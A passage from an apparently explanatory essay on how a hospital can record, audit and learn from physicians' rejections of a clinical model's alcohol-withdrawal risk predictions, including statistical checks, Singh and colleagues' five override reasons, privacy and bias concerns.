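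If A still wants nothing written down, his physician should explain what the ward needs to know and offer to write the least revealing entry that is safe. He can refuse the preventive care, but he can't reasonably expect her to give sedatives without recording why.

### Learning from the rejections

Once physicians record their reasons, a hospital can group similar rejections and count how they turn out. Suppose physicians withhold preventive care from 300 patients with a predicted withdrawal risk of 8% because they have found and confirmed another explanation for the blood tests. If the explanations were worthless, about 24 of these patients would develop withdrawal. If only six do, the rate is 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The whole range is below the 5% threshold, so the hospital could accept this reason with some confidence. One case among 30 patients would be weak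 evidence, because the true rate could be as high as 17%.

Rejections like the one for Patient A need a different check, because once patients receive preventive care, the hospital can't observe what would have happened without it. The hospital can instead count how many of these patients are heavy drinkers, for example from a blood test they agreed to. In the earlier example, preventive care was justified if the chance of heavy drinking was at least 40%. If only 10 of 100 such patients drink heavily, the physicians' suspicions added no information beyond A's record, because a tenth of all patients with that record drink heavily.

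A physician can be justified in rejecting a model's output even when the model is accurate. Its 2% estimate can be correct for patients with A's record as a group even if his physician correctly judges that A's own risk is higher. Changing the model because of such rejections could make it worse. Of 1,000 patients with A's record, 20 would have withdrawal without preventive care. If 40 of the 1,000 admit to heavy drinking and preventive care protects them all, only about 16 patients will have withdrawal. The 2% estimate would then look too high, but an analyst would be wrong to lower it, because preventive care prevented about four cases.

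Singh and colleagues suggest a different response for each of their five reasons for overriding software. If clinicians often know something the software lacks, developers should consider adding it as an input. If clinicians have the same information as the software but disagree with its recommendation, developers should examine the recommendation. Overrides caused by a lack of time are not evidence for or against the recommendation. If a hospital rule overrides the recommendation, the software's description of the setting should include that rule. Clinicians who lack the skill to act on good advice need training.

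Confusing these reasons can lead software to stop giving good advice. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a useful heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. Software that learned only from what clinicians accept would stop recommending the drug. To help prevent this, they propose recording the patient's condition, the recommendation, who the clinician was, how the clinician responded, what the clinician did instead, the outcome and how the organisation was paid.

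The obvious way to improve the withdrawal model would be to include patients' answers to a private questionnaire about alcohol, then check the new model's calibration before using it. The hospital would have to tell patients that their answers are used in a prediction, and some would then answer less honestly. The hospital should report the reasons for rejection only in broad groups, because a table showing one rejection for "alcohol" on a small ward could identify A.

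The hospital should also compare rejections across patient groups. If physicians often withhold preventive care from well-insured women because they "don't seem like drinkers", and those women develop alcohol withdrawal as often as the model predicted, the hospital needs to correct the physicians rather than the model.
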